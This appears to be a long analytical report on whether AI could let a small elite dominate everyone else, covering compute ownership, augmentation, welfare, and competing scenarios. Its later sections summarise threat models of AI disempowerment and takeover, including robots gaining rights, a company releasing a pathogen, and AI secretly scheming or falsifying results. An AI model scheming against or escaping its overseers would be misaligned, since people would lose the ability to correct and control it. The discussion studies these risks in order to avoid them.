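A basic income could give people a common cause, much as Social Security did for American pensioners. The speed of automation would matter too. If AI replaced translators one year and accountants the next, each group would be a small minority when it lost its income, and people who still had jobs might not want to support it. Natali worries that rapid change would leave people no time to organise, but if many people lost work at once, it would at least be obvious that they had the same problem.

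So far, the most visible opposition has come from politicians and the Pope rather than from displaced workers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop companies building AI data centres until there are federal safeguards. Sanders has also proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI. He wrote about the dignity of work and the concentration of power in a few companies.

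Natali says a papal letter is not a movement, and he is right that workers themselves have been quiet. But data centres may be easier for a movement to target than employers are. A company that wants to build one needs land, electricity and usually local permission, and people who live nearby can object whatever their jobs.

### What citizens could do with AI

Cheap AI would also be available to a government's opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could help small charities and activist groups compete with richer rivals. AI could also search budgets, contracts and court records that volunteers would never have time to read. The research on Chinese facial recognition monitored the government in this way, using its published contracts to find out what its police were buying and machine learning to sort the companies' software. But a government that disliked the attention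 could stop publishing its contracts.

AI might help with the collective-action problem, too. In the earlier example, 50,000 people would protest if each knew that the others were coming. A system they all trusted could collect secret pledges and announce the protest only once it had enough. But the police would try to get the names, and they could use AI agents to submit thousands of fake pledges, so that only a small crowd would turn up.

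People could also bargain with AI companies over information. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that AI systems depend on new research, new journalism and records of how people use the systems. One journalist has little bargaining power, because anyone can copy an article at almost no cost. If most journalists or scientists negotiated together, they could demand payment and limit how companies used their work. Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such groups don't break competition law.

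This would give people leverage that didn't depend on being employed, but only as long as AI companies needed new information from humans. It would do little for a driver or a cashier whose knowledge the companies didn't need. Each member would also be tempted to make a separate deal, which is another collective-action problem.

A movement that relied on AI to organise would usually depend on the company that supplied it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could decide which positions their systems will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them. Carvalho expects AI companies to gain the kind of power over whole countries that strikers have over employers, because they could cut off systems a country can't run without. A company could cut off a protest movement much more easily. Activists could instead run freely available models on their own computers, but these might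 be considerably weaker than the systems the government was using against them.

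## What an augmented minority would have that others lack

Activists whose AI is weaker than their government's are at a disadvantage, however able they are. Harari expects this kind of gap to extend to people's bodies and brains. In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from his book *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) predicts that wealth and power might pass to a tiny elite that owns the algorithms, while most people become unemployable. *Superhuman after all*, in The Long and Short, quotes another passage of the book, in which elites decide that it makes no sense to look after masses of poor people they don't need, and upgrade "a handful of superhumans" instead.

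Harari argues in *We can witness the most unequal societies in history* that dukes were never more talented than peasants and owed their position to unfair laws. He thinks the rich might really be more talented by 2100, which would make it almost impossible for anyone else to catch up. But Smith (2016) reports in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* that Harari called the rise of a superclass "a distant possibility".

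In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver described a similar division, between the "Gene-enriched" and the "Naturals". Clarke (2015), reviewing the book, describes its subject as "reprogenetics", the combination of reproductive and genetic technologies. *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006), from GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, describes the Gene-enriched as an aristocracy whose ancestors bought designer genes for their children. In Silver's scenario, set in 2350, the Gene-enriched are about a tenth of Americans and run the economy, while Naturals do low-paid service work.

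Silver's Naturals are poor, but they have jobs and could in principle strike, whereas Harari's useless class couldn't because machines would do its work. The same machines could make good genes less valuable, since a gifted surgeon has little advantage over other people if a robot operates better than she does. So an augmentation would give a minority lasting power only if other people couldn't soon get it and it was still worth having once AI outperformed everyone.

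### Access to the strongest AI

A few people can already use AI that others can't buy. In September 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. These restrictions are meant for safety, as was the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they still leave some people with abilities that others lack.

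So far, such advantages have not lasted long. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models overall. Its estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year gives a rough idea of what a delay costs. People who are $L$ years behind pay

$$13^{L}$$

times as much for the same performance. A delay of three months makes AI about 1.9 times as expensive, and a delay of a year makes it 13 times as expensive.

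Open models may be further behind on real work than on benchmarks, and companies could stop publishing them. The bigger risk is that progress speeds up. If AI took over AI research and prices fell ten times as fast, a three-month delay would be like two and a half years at today's pace, and people three months behind would pay about 600 times as much as those ahead.

Even a short lead could have permanent effects if a small group used it to stage the kind of coup Davidson and his co-authors describe. The new rulers would still be in charge when everyone else got a comparable model three months later.

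### Ownership of computing power

Even when everyone can use the same AI, some people can afford to run much more of it than others. Suppose an AI agent costs $10,000 a year. A household that spends $1,000 a year on AI can run one agent for about five weeks, while a company that spends $1 billion can run 100,000 agents all year. If the price falls 13-fold, the household can afford 1.3 agents and the company 1.3 million. The household is much better off with a full-time tutor and accountant, but the company still has a million times as many agents.

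For many purposes, such as education, this difference wouldn't matter, since nobody needs a million tutors. But in a lawsuit, an election campaign or a stock market, people's chances depend on what their opponents have, so cheaper AI for everyone doesn't help the weaker side catch up.

Ownership can also bring leverage. In his essay, Harari imagines one company controlling the software for every self-driving vehicle in Britain. The power to halt transport, which thousands of drivers share today, would then belong to the company's owners.

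Very few people can afford to own computing power on this scale, even though AI is getting cheaper to use. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the hardware for the leading system in March 2025 cost $7 billion, and that the cost of leading systems had doubled every year. In the researchers' data, companies' share of computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell.

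Ordinary people can buy shares in the companies that own these systems, but shares don't always bring control. Mark Zuckerberg has had about 60 percent of the votes at Meta while owning about 13 percent of the company. He can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on what the company's systems do, even though they receive most of the profit.

Owners would still need the state's protection, since data centres are hard to move and a government can seize them or cut off their electricity.

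### Neural interfaces

A neural interface records brain activity and translates it into computer commands. Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, aims in the long term to join people to AI. But its *Clinical Trials* page lists current trials only for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment, plus an upcoming one for people with severe vision impairment. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, the company had 21 participants by late January 2026, and no health authority has approved its implant.

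The results are impressive for people who can't otherwise type or speak. Neuralink says some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In autumn 2026, it claimed 75 words a minute for a system that restores speech, but El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that this prototype has no scientific or regulatory certification. A Californian university team reported 78 words a minute in 2023, with about a quarter of the words wrong.

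BrainGate, an academic project, is slower but very accurate. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), one participant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 percent of them wrong. The other participant, who has the nerve disease ALS, typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

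Measuring these speeds in bits makes them easier to compare with what healthy people can do. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count five characters per word and, because English is so predictable, about one bit per character. The last column below shows all five speeds converted by their method.

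| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing with imagined fingers | 40 | 3.3 |
| Neuralink speech prototype | 75 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

Implants do better at moving a cursor. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that one Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's previous record of 10.39. By Neuralink's own figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. Laboratories use different tests, so these results are hard to compare with other teams' or with the typing speeds above. Patients may benefit more from faster recalibration, which now takes some of them 10 minutes a week instead of 10 minutes a day.

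In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk suggests that implants could become much faster, reaching 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within about five years.

Zheng and Meister think this is impossible because the brain itself is the bottleneck. They find that people doing very different tasks process only about 10 bits of useful information per second. A speedcuber who memorised a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second while inspecting it, when his hands had little to do. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for people's feeling that they have far more in their heads than they can express. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

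The exact limit is uncertain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the estimate of 10 bits per second as contested and puts speech at about 39. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, puts the limit below 50. Musk's million bits per second would still be 20,000 times Angle's limit. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its device, but that benchmark measures how much information the device can collect, not how fast someone can decide what to say.

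Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why collecting more brain signals may not help much. An implant might detect a word that its user considered and rejected, so the user still has to choose and confirm what to say. Software that predicts the next word can save some of this effort, but the gains shrink once the user's own decisions take up most of the time. Jiang also doubts that implants could upload skills. Copying a pianist's brain activity wouldn't make someone else a pianist, because their hands, muscles and past practice would differ. But Jiang accepts that people may have a faster inner stream of thought that nobody has measured.

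A faster connection would save little time for someone who directs AI agents. If a manager spends six minutes of every hour giving instructions, an implant that made this instant would let her do at most 11 percent more work. She would still have to decide what she wanted and read the results.

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Neuralink's financial projections assumed a payment of $50,000 per operation and 20,000 operations a year by 2031. If healthy people could eventually buy an implant at that price, many in rich countries could afford one. Those who couldn't would lose little, because a keyboard or a microphone does nearly the same job.

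### Embryo selection and drugs

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already use polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, to choose among their embryos. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the embryo with the best score, rather than one at random, would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average.

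The average gain is roughly

$$G = \frac{\sigma\, r\, e_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), $r$ is the correlation between the score and the trait, and $e_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ embryos is expected to be above the average. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the fact that siblings differ genetically less than strangers do. With five embryos and a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 2.5 points. Ten embryos would raise it to only 3.3. If scientists doubled the correlation and found a way to give parents 100 embryos, it would be about 11.

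Some companies already promise more than Karavani and colleagues found. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and claimed it could raise IQ by more than six points. The gain for any one child is very uncertain. When Karavani and colleagues studied large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

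Reviews of the field are mostly sceptical. Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), in *What's the use?*, discuss a theoretical study of disease screening and conclude that selecting against traits influenced by many genes has few benefits. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* warns that the scores are less useful for individuals than for populations and predict best for people who resemble those in the original research. Most of that research has used people of European ancestry.

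*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes whole-genome testing of embryos as affordable and says patients in some countries can already buy this kind of screening. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies do not consider it ready for clinical use. Rich parents could therefore get a head start, but the test is unlikely to stay exclusive for long. The IVF it requires is a bigger barrier because it is expensive and physically demanding.

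The delay would matter much more than the price. A child whose parents select her as an embryo in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051, and selecting again among her children would take another generation. Gene editing could in principle raise intelligence more, but thousands of variants affect it, most very slightly, and the delay would be the same. An extra six IQ points would do little to offset 25 years of progress in AI.

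Drugs work much faster, but their effects are small. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found that modafinil improved performance on mental tasks by about 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by about 0.21. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers a stimulant or a placebo before asking them to solve difficult puzzles. The drugs made people try harder but choose worse moves. Modafinil and methylphenidate are both sold as cheap generics, so even a better drug of this kind would probably spread quickly.

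### Whether people improve on AI alone

Any advantage from implants or genes depends on a person joined to AI doing better than AI alone. For a while, chess seemed to show this was possible. The former world champion Garry Kasparov played the first "advanced chess" match in 1998, with each player able to consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at managing their programs. The economist Tyler Cowen later used such teams as a model for a future in which people who work well with machines prosper.

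Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In top correspondence chess, where players can use computers and take days over each move, nearly every game is now a draw. Skilled human-computer teams clearly beat the best programs for perhaps a decade.

Chess is an unusually well-defined task, but research on other work has found something similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested much weaker AI than today's.

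More recent studies give little reason to think stronger AI has made people more valuable partners. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. AI systems given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same systems did so in less than 35 percent, partly because they left out important details. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also did worse than the AI, even when it coached them.

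People can still improve on a system that is usually better than they are if they know when to overrule it. The change in the share of correct answers is

$$q\,(h-a)$$

where $q$ is the share of cases in which the person overrules the AI, and $h$ and $a$ are how often the person and the AI are right in those cases. Suppose a doctor who overrules the AI in a tenth of cases is right in 70 percent of them. If the AI would have been right in 95 percent of those cases, the doctor makes the overall result 2.5 percentage points worse. If she has picked out difficult cases in which the AI would have been right only half the time, she improves it by 2 points. As AI makes fewer mistakes, she will find it harder to tell when she should overrule it.

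AI can also be better than people at part of a job without being able to do the rest, which is why developers still have to review and release the code it writes. Skilled people will remain valuable partners as long as such gaps exist, but the gaps can close without machines matching every human ability.

### Augmentation for everyone

Some people see augmentation as a remedy for economic irrelevance rather than a source of inequality. *Labor-Replacing AI Could Lead to Human Disempowerment*, a short guide to possible research, suggests that better AI tools and neural interfaces could make people "more economically capable" and let more of them do highly skilled work. Musk has given a similar reason for founding Neuralink. He thinks people communicate too slowly with their fingers and need a faster connection to live in symbiosis with AI.

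AI tools have already narrowed some gaps between workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15 percent more problems per hour. New or less skilled workers improved much more, which is the opposite of what Harari predicted. This result fits Acemoglu's proposal for AI that helps electricians and nurses do harder work.

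But the same technology could eventually answer the calls by itself. In the earlier wage example, cheap computing limited a person's pay to 8 cents an hour. An augmentation that doubled the person's output would raise the limit to 16 cents. If the machine also became ten times as productive at the same hourly cost, the limit would fall to 1.6 cents. So augmentation can keep people economically useful only if it improves them about as fast as AI improves, or lets them do something AI can't.

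Neural interfaces seem unlikely to do either, given how slowly people make decisions. Shared AI tools could still be worth having for political reasons. The guide also suggests "AI delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. Even if nobody needed a person's work, a delegate could help her challenge a new law or an unfair benefit cut. As with votes, this would help only if the government or the courts took notice.

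### Which advantages would last

Bodily enhancement is harder for a government to confiscate than wealth, which is why Harari's biological castes sound so permanent. But a somewhat better brain is of limited use if machines are much better still, and the available evidence suggests that enhancement will improve people far more slowly than engineers improve AI. Implants, embryo selection and drugs are therefore unlikely to divide people for long, unless AI progress stalls for decades.

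Owners don't have this problem, because they don't need to outperform their machines. An heir of average intelligence who controlled a million loyal AI agents, and gave them orders by telephone, would have more power than a genius who controlled none. Ownership of computing power is therefore the most likely basis for a lasting division, especially if the owners also control the government that protects their property. Exclusive access to strong AI would matter mainly as a way to gain that control before others caught up.

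The owners' position could still be weaker than it looks. If overruling AI often makes its decisions worse, owners who do it will tend to lose money to owners who don't, and competition will push owners to hand over more decisions. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, Korinek describes a possible economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines". Harari also thinks that authority could eventually pass from the elite to the algorithms, leaving the rich as redundant as everyone else.

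## How the minority and the majority could separate

Writers who expect AI to divide a powerful minority from everyone else disagree about what the division would look like. Some imagine a comfortable public with no say in government. Others imagine rich families who need nothing from outside their own estates, and a few think the rich would lose control as well. These are scenarios rather than forecasts. Each depends on several steps, so it helps to ask which step is most likely to fail and what people would notice if the scenario were coming true.

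### Comfortable citizens without influence

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti explains how an economy could run without wages if machines did nearly all the work. The government buys missiles from an arms company, and the money passes through factories, smelters and mines that AI runs. The government taxes this activity to pay for welfare, which people spend on rent and on food from farms and supermarkets that AI also runs.

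Workers might win these payments while employers still needed their labor. Later, politicians could pay more attention to the companies that supplied the tax revenue, and elections would continue but decide less and less. Carvalho thinks many people might not object, because AI could distract them with films starring them and with custom-made artificial partners. These people would lose power relative to the minority, but not in absolute terms.

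Keeping people comfortable might cost the owners very little. Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, imagines American billionaires giving 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. He calculates that the gift could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth once their fortunes had doubled 16 times, or grown about 65,000-fold. That would take 160 years if fortunes doubled every decade, or 16 years if they doubled every year.

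The doubtful assumption is that those in power would keep paying people who could no longer force them to. Land doesn't double every year, and a government in an arms race might prefer to spend the money on AI. Laine notes that only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, so generous governments would face many rivals with less reason to be generous. A warning sign would be if changes of government no longer affected the size of the payments or the taxes on AI companies.

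### Owners who need nothing from anyone else

Carvalho describes a much worse outcome, though one he considers unlikely, where a tiny elite withdraws into "palace households". He assumes that AI and robots can provide everything the elite wants, and that surveillance and virtual entertainment keep everyone else quiet.

In Carvalho's account, governments first exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data so that they can keep up with China. Governments then finance the companies and guard their secrets, until the companies are hard to tell from the state. With cheap government-backed credit, the companies buy up their suppliers and business customers. They can also wait until a firm has dismissed most of its accountants, then raise the price of the AI that replaced them. Carvalho thinks rich families could withdraw even if AI companies never became this dominant, as long as the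 families no longer needed workers.

Carvalho's main example is a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells the cars and spends the profit on food, clothing, cooks, cleaners and gardeners. The state can tax the profit, the wages and the purchases. He then imagines the family using the factory to build robots, which do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land. Nobody buys or sells anything, so the state has no transactions to tax.

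Invented figures can help separate the effect of automation from the effect of withdrawal. Suppose the factory sells $100 million of cars a year and pays $60 million in wages and $20 million to suppliers, leaving a profit of $20 million. The state taxes wages at 30 percent, profit at 25 percent, the family's dividends at 20 percent, and the $10 million of goods the family buys at 10 percent. In the second row of the table, machines replace the workers at no extra cost and the price of cars stays the same.

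| What the factory does | Tax on wages | Tax on profit and dividends | Tax on purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells cars that workers build | $18 million | $8 million | $1 million | $27 million |
| Sells cars that machines build | $0 | $32 million | $1 million | $33 million |
| Builds robots for the family | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Automation alone need not reduce the state's revenue if the state taxes profits, but that revenue disappears when the family stops selling things. Gross domestic product would also fall, although the family might live better than before, and Carvalho thinks the statistic would become meaningless.

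Carvalho argues that rich families served by robots would have none of the ties that bound rich and poor together even under feudalism. A feudal lord couldn't grow his own food or run his estate alone, so he depended on a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom gave him obligations to them. Carvalho expects the families served by robots to keep research for themselves as well, including work on genetic engineering and ageing.

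Complete self-sufficiency is the weakest part of the scenario. A car factory can't make advanced chips, medicines or every metal a robot needs, so the families would have to trade. Carvalho suggests they might trade only with one another, but the state could tax any of that trade it could observe. It could also tax property. A 1 percent tax on land and machinery worth $500 million would raise $5 million a year, whatever the family did with them.

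Withdrawal might not hurt the majority much if the rich left enough land and energy behind. People could go on working for one another, like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AGI. They would be in serious trouble if the estates took most of the land and energy. One sign of withdrawal would be rising electricity use and robot production on private sites while recorded sales and tax revenue fell.

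### Economic speciation

Hunter-Torricke worked for Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg before leaving the technology industry in October 2025. In *Another Future is Possible*, he describes a division he thinks could emerge by the middle of the century, which he calls "economic speciation." An elite would have AI-augmented abilities, luxurious lives and longer lifespans, while a global majority would have permanently lost economic prospects, health care and political power.

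Hunter-Torricke doesn't discuss inheritance. The division would become hereditary only if rich parents passed on their shares, their access to the best AI and perhaps enhanced bodies, while everyone else remained unable to get them. Biological speciation, in which two populations can no longer interbreed, would take far longer.

Longer lives could entrench fortunes even if no one became more intelligent. Suppose a fortune grows by 6 percent a year, and at each owner's death the state takes 40 percent and three children split the rest equally. If owners die in years 30 and 60, each heir then has about 1.3 times the original fortune. If the first owner lives until year 60, each heir receives about 6.6 times the original.

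But the elite would struggle to keep these advantages to itself. The available forms of augmentation either spread quickly or give people little advantage over AI, and a drug that is cheap to make is hard to keep exclusive once its patent expires. A wider gap in life expectancy would not be enough to confirm the scenario, since rich people already tend to live longer. A treatment that added decades to people's lives and stayed out of ordinary people's reach long after its patent expired would be stronger evidence.

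### The owners lose control too

Borretti thinks the owners would lose their power soon after the workers. He pictures a pyramid with machines at the bottom, the state at the top and a very thin layer of shareholders between them. The shareholders do no necessary work and have no army. In a war, the state would want their planes and factories, and it could seize them without losing any output.

The people running the state would be next. They need sleep and know only a fraction of what the AI systems know, so a country that waited for human approval would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Borretti compares the advantage to having radios while the enemy relies on bicycle messengers. Leaders would end up choosing from lists of options that AI systems had written.

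One objection is that democracies have often outcompeted dictatorships, so a country where people and AI shared decisions might do better than one that AI ran alone. Borretti replies that all the competitors so far have been human. He thinks a democracy of apes would lose to a dictatorship of humans, because the difference in intelligence would matter far more than the form of government.

Borretti's argument assumes that AI is obedient enough to work for whoever seizes it. If it is, leaders could also order it to return the decisions they had handed over. They might not dare to during a war, but in peacetime they could agree with rival countries to let only humans make certain decisions. The last step of his argument therefore depends heavily on a constant military threat, unless AI stops obeying. Borretti doubts that a far superior intelligence would be content to serve people forever.

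Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a different route, in which people gradually give robots legal rights. Their paper sets out ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans, in the hope that people will avoid them. In this scenario, nobody intends to kill anyone:

1. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people befriend them because they are patient and good at keeping secrets.
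2. Campaigners argue that robots are conscious beings whom people treat as slaves, and some countries give them rights.
3. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which later stand for election themselves.
4. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the world's main producers and consumers. Humans become a minority of voters.
5. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farms, and most of the remaining humans starve.

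By the fourth stage, only a few people still matter economically, because they own robots in places that still allow people to own them. The dates look very early, but the order of events matters more. Giving robots the vote is probably the least likely step, since whoever owned the robot factories could win an election by building more robots. Robots could get property rights sooner, because companies already own property without being able to vote. Early signs would include a country letting an AI system own assets in its own name, or an army dropping the requirement that a human approve major attacks.

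### Power stays widely spread

Power might not become concentrated if AI were cheap enough for anyone to run, if rival elites needed public support, or if governments acted early. Carvalho thinks cheap AI became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which matched leading American systems at lower cost. If small organisations could run AGI on their own computers, no company could threaten a country by cutting off its access to AGI.

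Profits could still end up in a few hands. Carvalho points out that investors in the late 1990s expected Cisco, which supplied internet equipment, to become hugely profitable, but platforms such as Google and Amazon gained the most from the internet. The companies that gain the most from AI could likewise be those that sell services built on other companies' models.

*How AI will change society* (Loury, 2026) argues that the effect on inequality depends on how AI interacts with human ability. If AI makes able people more productive, they will pull further ahead. If it does work that once required exceptional ability, that ability will be worth less and inequality may narrow, but only between workers. If AI eventually replaced both the brilliant lawyer and the average one, the gap between them would shrink while both fell further behind the owners.

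Carvalho's main proposal is stricter competition policy. Regulators usually ask how much of a market one company has, and he wants them to also ask how much of the economy one person controls. In his example, someone buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The buyer then controls companies worth a combined $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits.

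He expects AI companies to lobby hard against such rules, so citizens might have to rely on rivalry within the elite to get them passed. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) favours spreading capital ownership, since new technology tends to concentrate capital income.

Reforms are the most fragile part of this scenario, because the public would have to demand them before the damage was obvious. They might also protect only some countries. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the lasting division could be between countries with and without their own frontier AI, rather than between classes. A basic income in the United States would not help a laid-off call-centre worker in Manila. Laine adds that rich countries that no longer needed immigrants' work would have less reason to admit them.

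If power remained widely spread, new companies would regularly overtake the largest AI companies, and parliaments would still pass laws those companies opposed.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Order of events | Step most likely to fail | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable citizens without influence | Plentiful output that the state can tax | Jobs go, payments begin, votes lose their effect | Rulers keep paying people who can't make them pay | Elections stop affecting payments and taxes on AI |
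| Self-sufficient estates | Robots meet all the owners' needs, and others can't resist | Owners stop hiring, then stop selling, and tax revenue collapses | Estates manage without outside trade | Private energy use rises while recorded sales fall |
| Economic speciation | Enhancement and longer life stay exclusive | Rich people buy advantages and pass them to their children | The elite keeps the advantages to itself | Major treatments stay exclusive after patents expire |
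| Owners lose control too | Competition favours AI decisions, or robots gain rights | Workers, owners and then officials lose their roles | Leaders can't take decisions back, or robots get the vote | AI owns assets, or armies stop requiring human approval |
| Power stays widely spread | Cheap AI, rival elites or early reform | Competition and new laws limit concentration | Reform comes before the damage is obvious | New companies overtake the largest, and laws still constrain them |

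### How entry to the elite could close

In several of these scenarios, people born outside the elite can't join it. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, describe a present-day elite whose members are in the top tenth of the population for wages, income from capital and total income. They make up about 3 percent of Americans, compared with less than 1 percent of Mexicans. Their share of the American population has grown since the early 1980s, while children's chances of moving up from their parents' position have fallen.

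The essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Internazionale, 2026), puts this elite's income from capital at about $20,500 per person a year, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. About 60 percent of American households have almost no such income. An elite family can live on its investments after losing a job, and on its salaries after a stock market crash. In a post for the Stone Center (2025), Milanović writes that this group strongly supports private property, unlike the usual image of the professional middle class.

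Education is the main way into the elite, and it is already very unequal. Milanović and Gilman cite the legal scholar Daniel Markovits, who estimates that the richest parents' extra spending on a child's education is worth as much as a $10 million inheritance. The elite justifies its wealth by saying that its members are useful and that anyone who studies and works hard can join them. Joining is difficult today, and AI could make it impossible.

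Suppose a surgeon from a poor family saves $150,000 a year and earns 5 percent on her investments. After 30 years she has about $10 million. If AI reduces her pay to what she needs to live on, she saves nothing and never joins the elite. An heir who starts with $10 million and reinvests the same 5 percent return has about $43 million after 30 years without doing any work.

Starting a company is another way to join the minority. Laine observes that rich people today find it surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because talent is rare, difficult to recognise and not always for sale. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin, which had much more money than SpaceX for most of its history, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, but SpaceX became far more successful.

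AI would remove this obstacle because anyone who could pay for the computing could copy the best AI scientist or manager. Investors might then start hundreds of AI-run companies instead of looking for human founders. Laine thinks politics might be the route into the elite that AI affects least, since most people would still want human politicians. He mainly fears a static society, where even well-fed people can't change their own position or much else.

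AI currently helps outsiders too, because a founder with little money can use it to do work that used to require a large staff. This advantage would disappear once richer competitors could run more of the same AI. The rich would also keep some of their advantage as investors. Piketty, whom Trammell cites, found that America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI might give small savers equally good advice, but it wouldn't give them access to investments that are open only to the rich.

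### Why a closed elite might not last

Fortunes often shrink because heirs manage them badly, new companies overtake old ones, or families divide them. AI could prevent much of the bad management, and old companies would be safer if outsiders couldn't compete. Families would still divide their wealth, spend it and give it away, and governments could still tax it. In the example of the fortune that grows by 6 percent a year, with deaths 30 years apart, a 40 percent tax and a split among three heirs left each heir with only a little more than the original fortune.

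In *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*, Gardels expects the concentration of wealth among technology billionaires to provoke a revolt. *The Great Leveler*, which Laine cites, offers some historical support, since it attributes large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever to peaceful political choice.

AI could weaken most of these forces. Total war reduced inequality partly because governments needed mass armies, and revolutions need crowds that the police can't stop. The Black Death raised wages by making workers scarce, but scarcity would make little difference if nobody needed workers. State collapse could still wipe out fortunes by leaving nobody to enforce property rights, but it would be a terrible way to reduce inequality.

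Competition within the elite helps ordinary people only if the rivals need something from them, such as votes or purchases. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies become able to mine, build and defend themselves without outside help, and their staff become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. One company attacks a foreign government's drone bases without permission. The company's own government responds with force, and other companies begin fighting their governments too. Eventually, one company releases a lethal pathogen after vaccinating its own staff, and most people die.

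States can also expropriate the rich, as Borretti stresses, but he and Carvalho disagree about whether states would. Borretti thinks the state would win any confrontation because it controls the weapons and wouldn't let companies have their own. Carvalho expects governments and AI companies to become so closely connected that officials would have little desire to confront the owners. Expropriation would help the majority only if the state were still accountable to them; otherwise it would replace one group of rulers with another.

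### Whether a few people or AI systems would end up in control

Carvalho fears a human elite, while Kulveit and colleagues think people in general, including the rich, could lose control to AI. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued in an online discussion that power is more likely to end up with a few people than with machines. The critic assumes that developers will be able to stop AI from telling serious lies or falsifying its results, that nobody will give AI strong property rights until it reliably shares human values, and that there will be no all-out global war.

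If all three assumptions are true, owners will know what their AI is doing and can redirect it. Shareholders today often don't know how their companies work, but they still receive the profits. The critic asks how they would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop obviously harmful projects. The critic is not certain of the assumptions, though, and puts the chance that AI able to replace people would secretly scheme against them at perhaps 20 percent.

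One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people could lose control even without lies, war or formal rights for AI systems. Companies already do harm by pursuing profit ruthlessly within the law. A chief executive who notices the harm may be unable to stop it, because a rival will carry on. AI systems could also gain the powers of owners in practice if people who let them make decisions did better than those who didn't.

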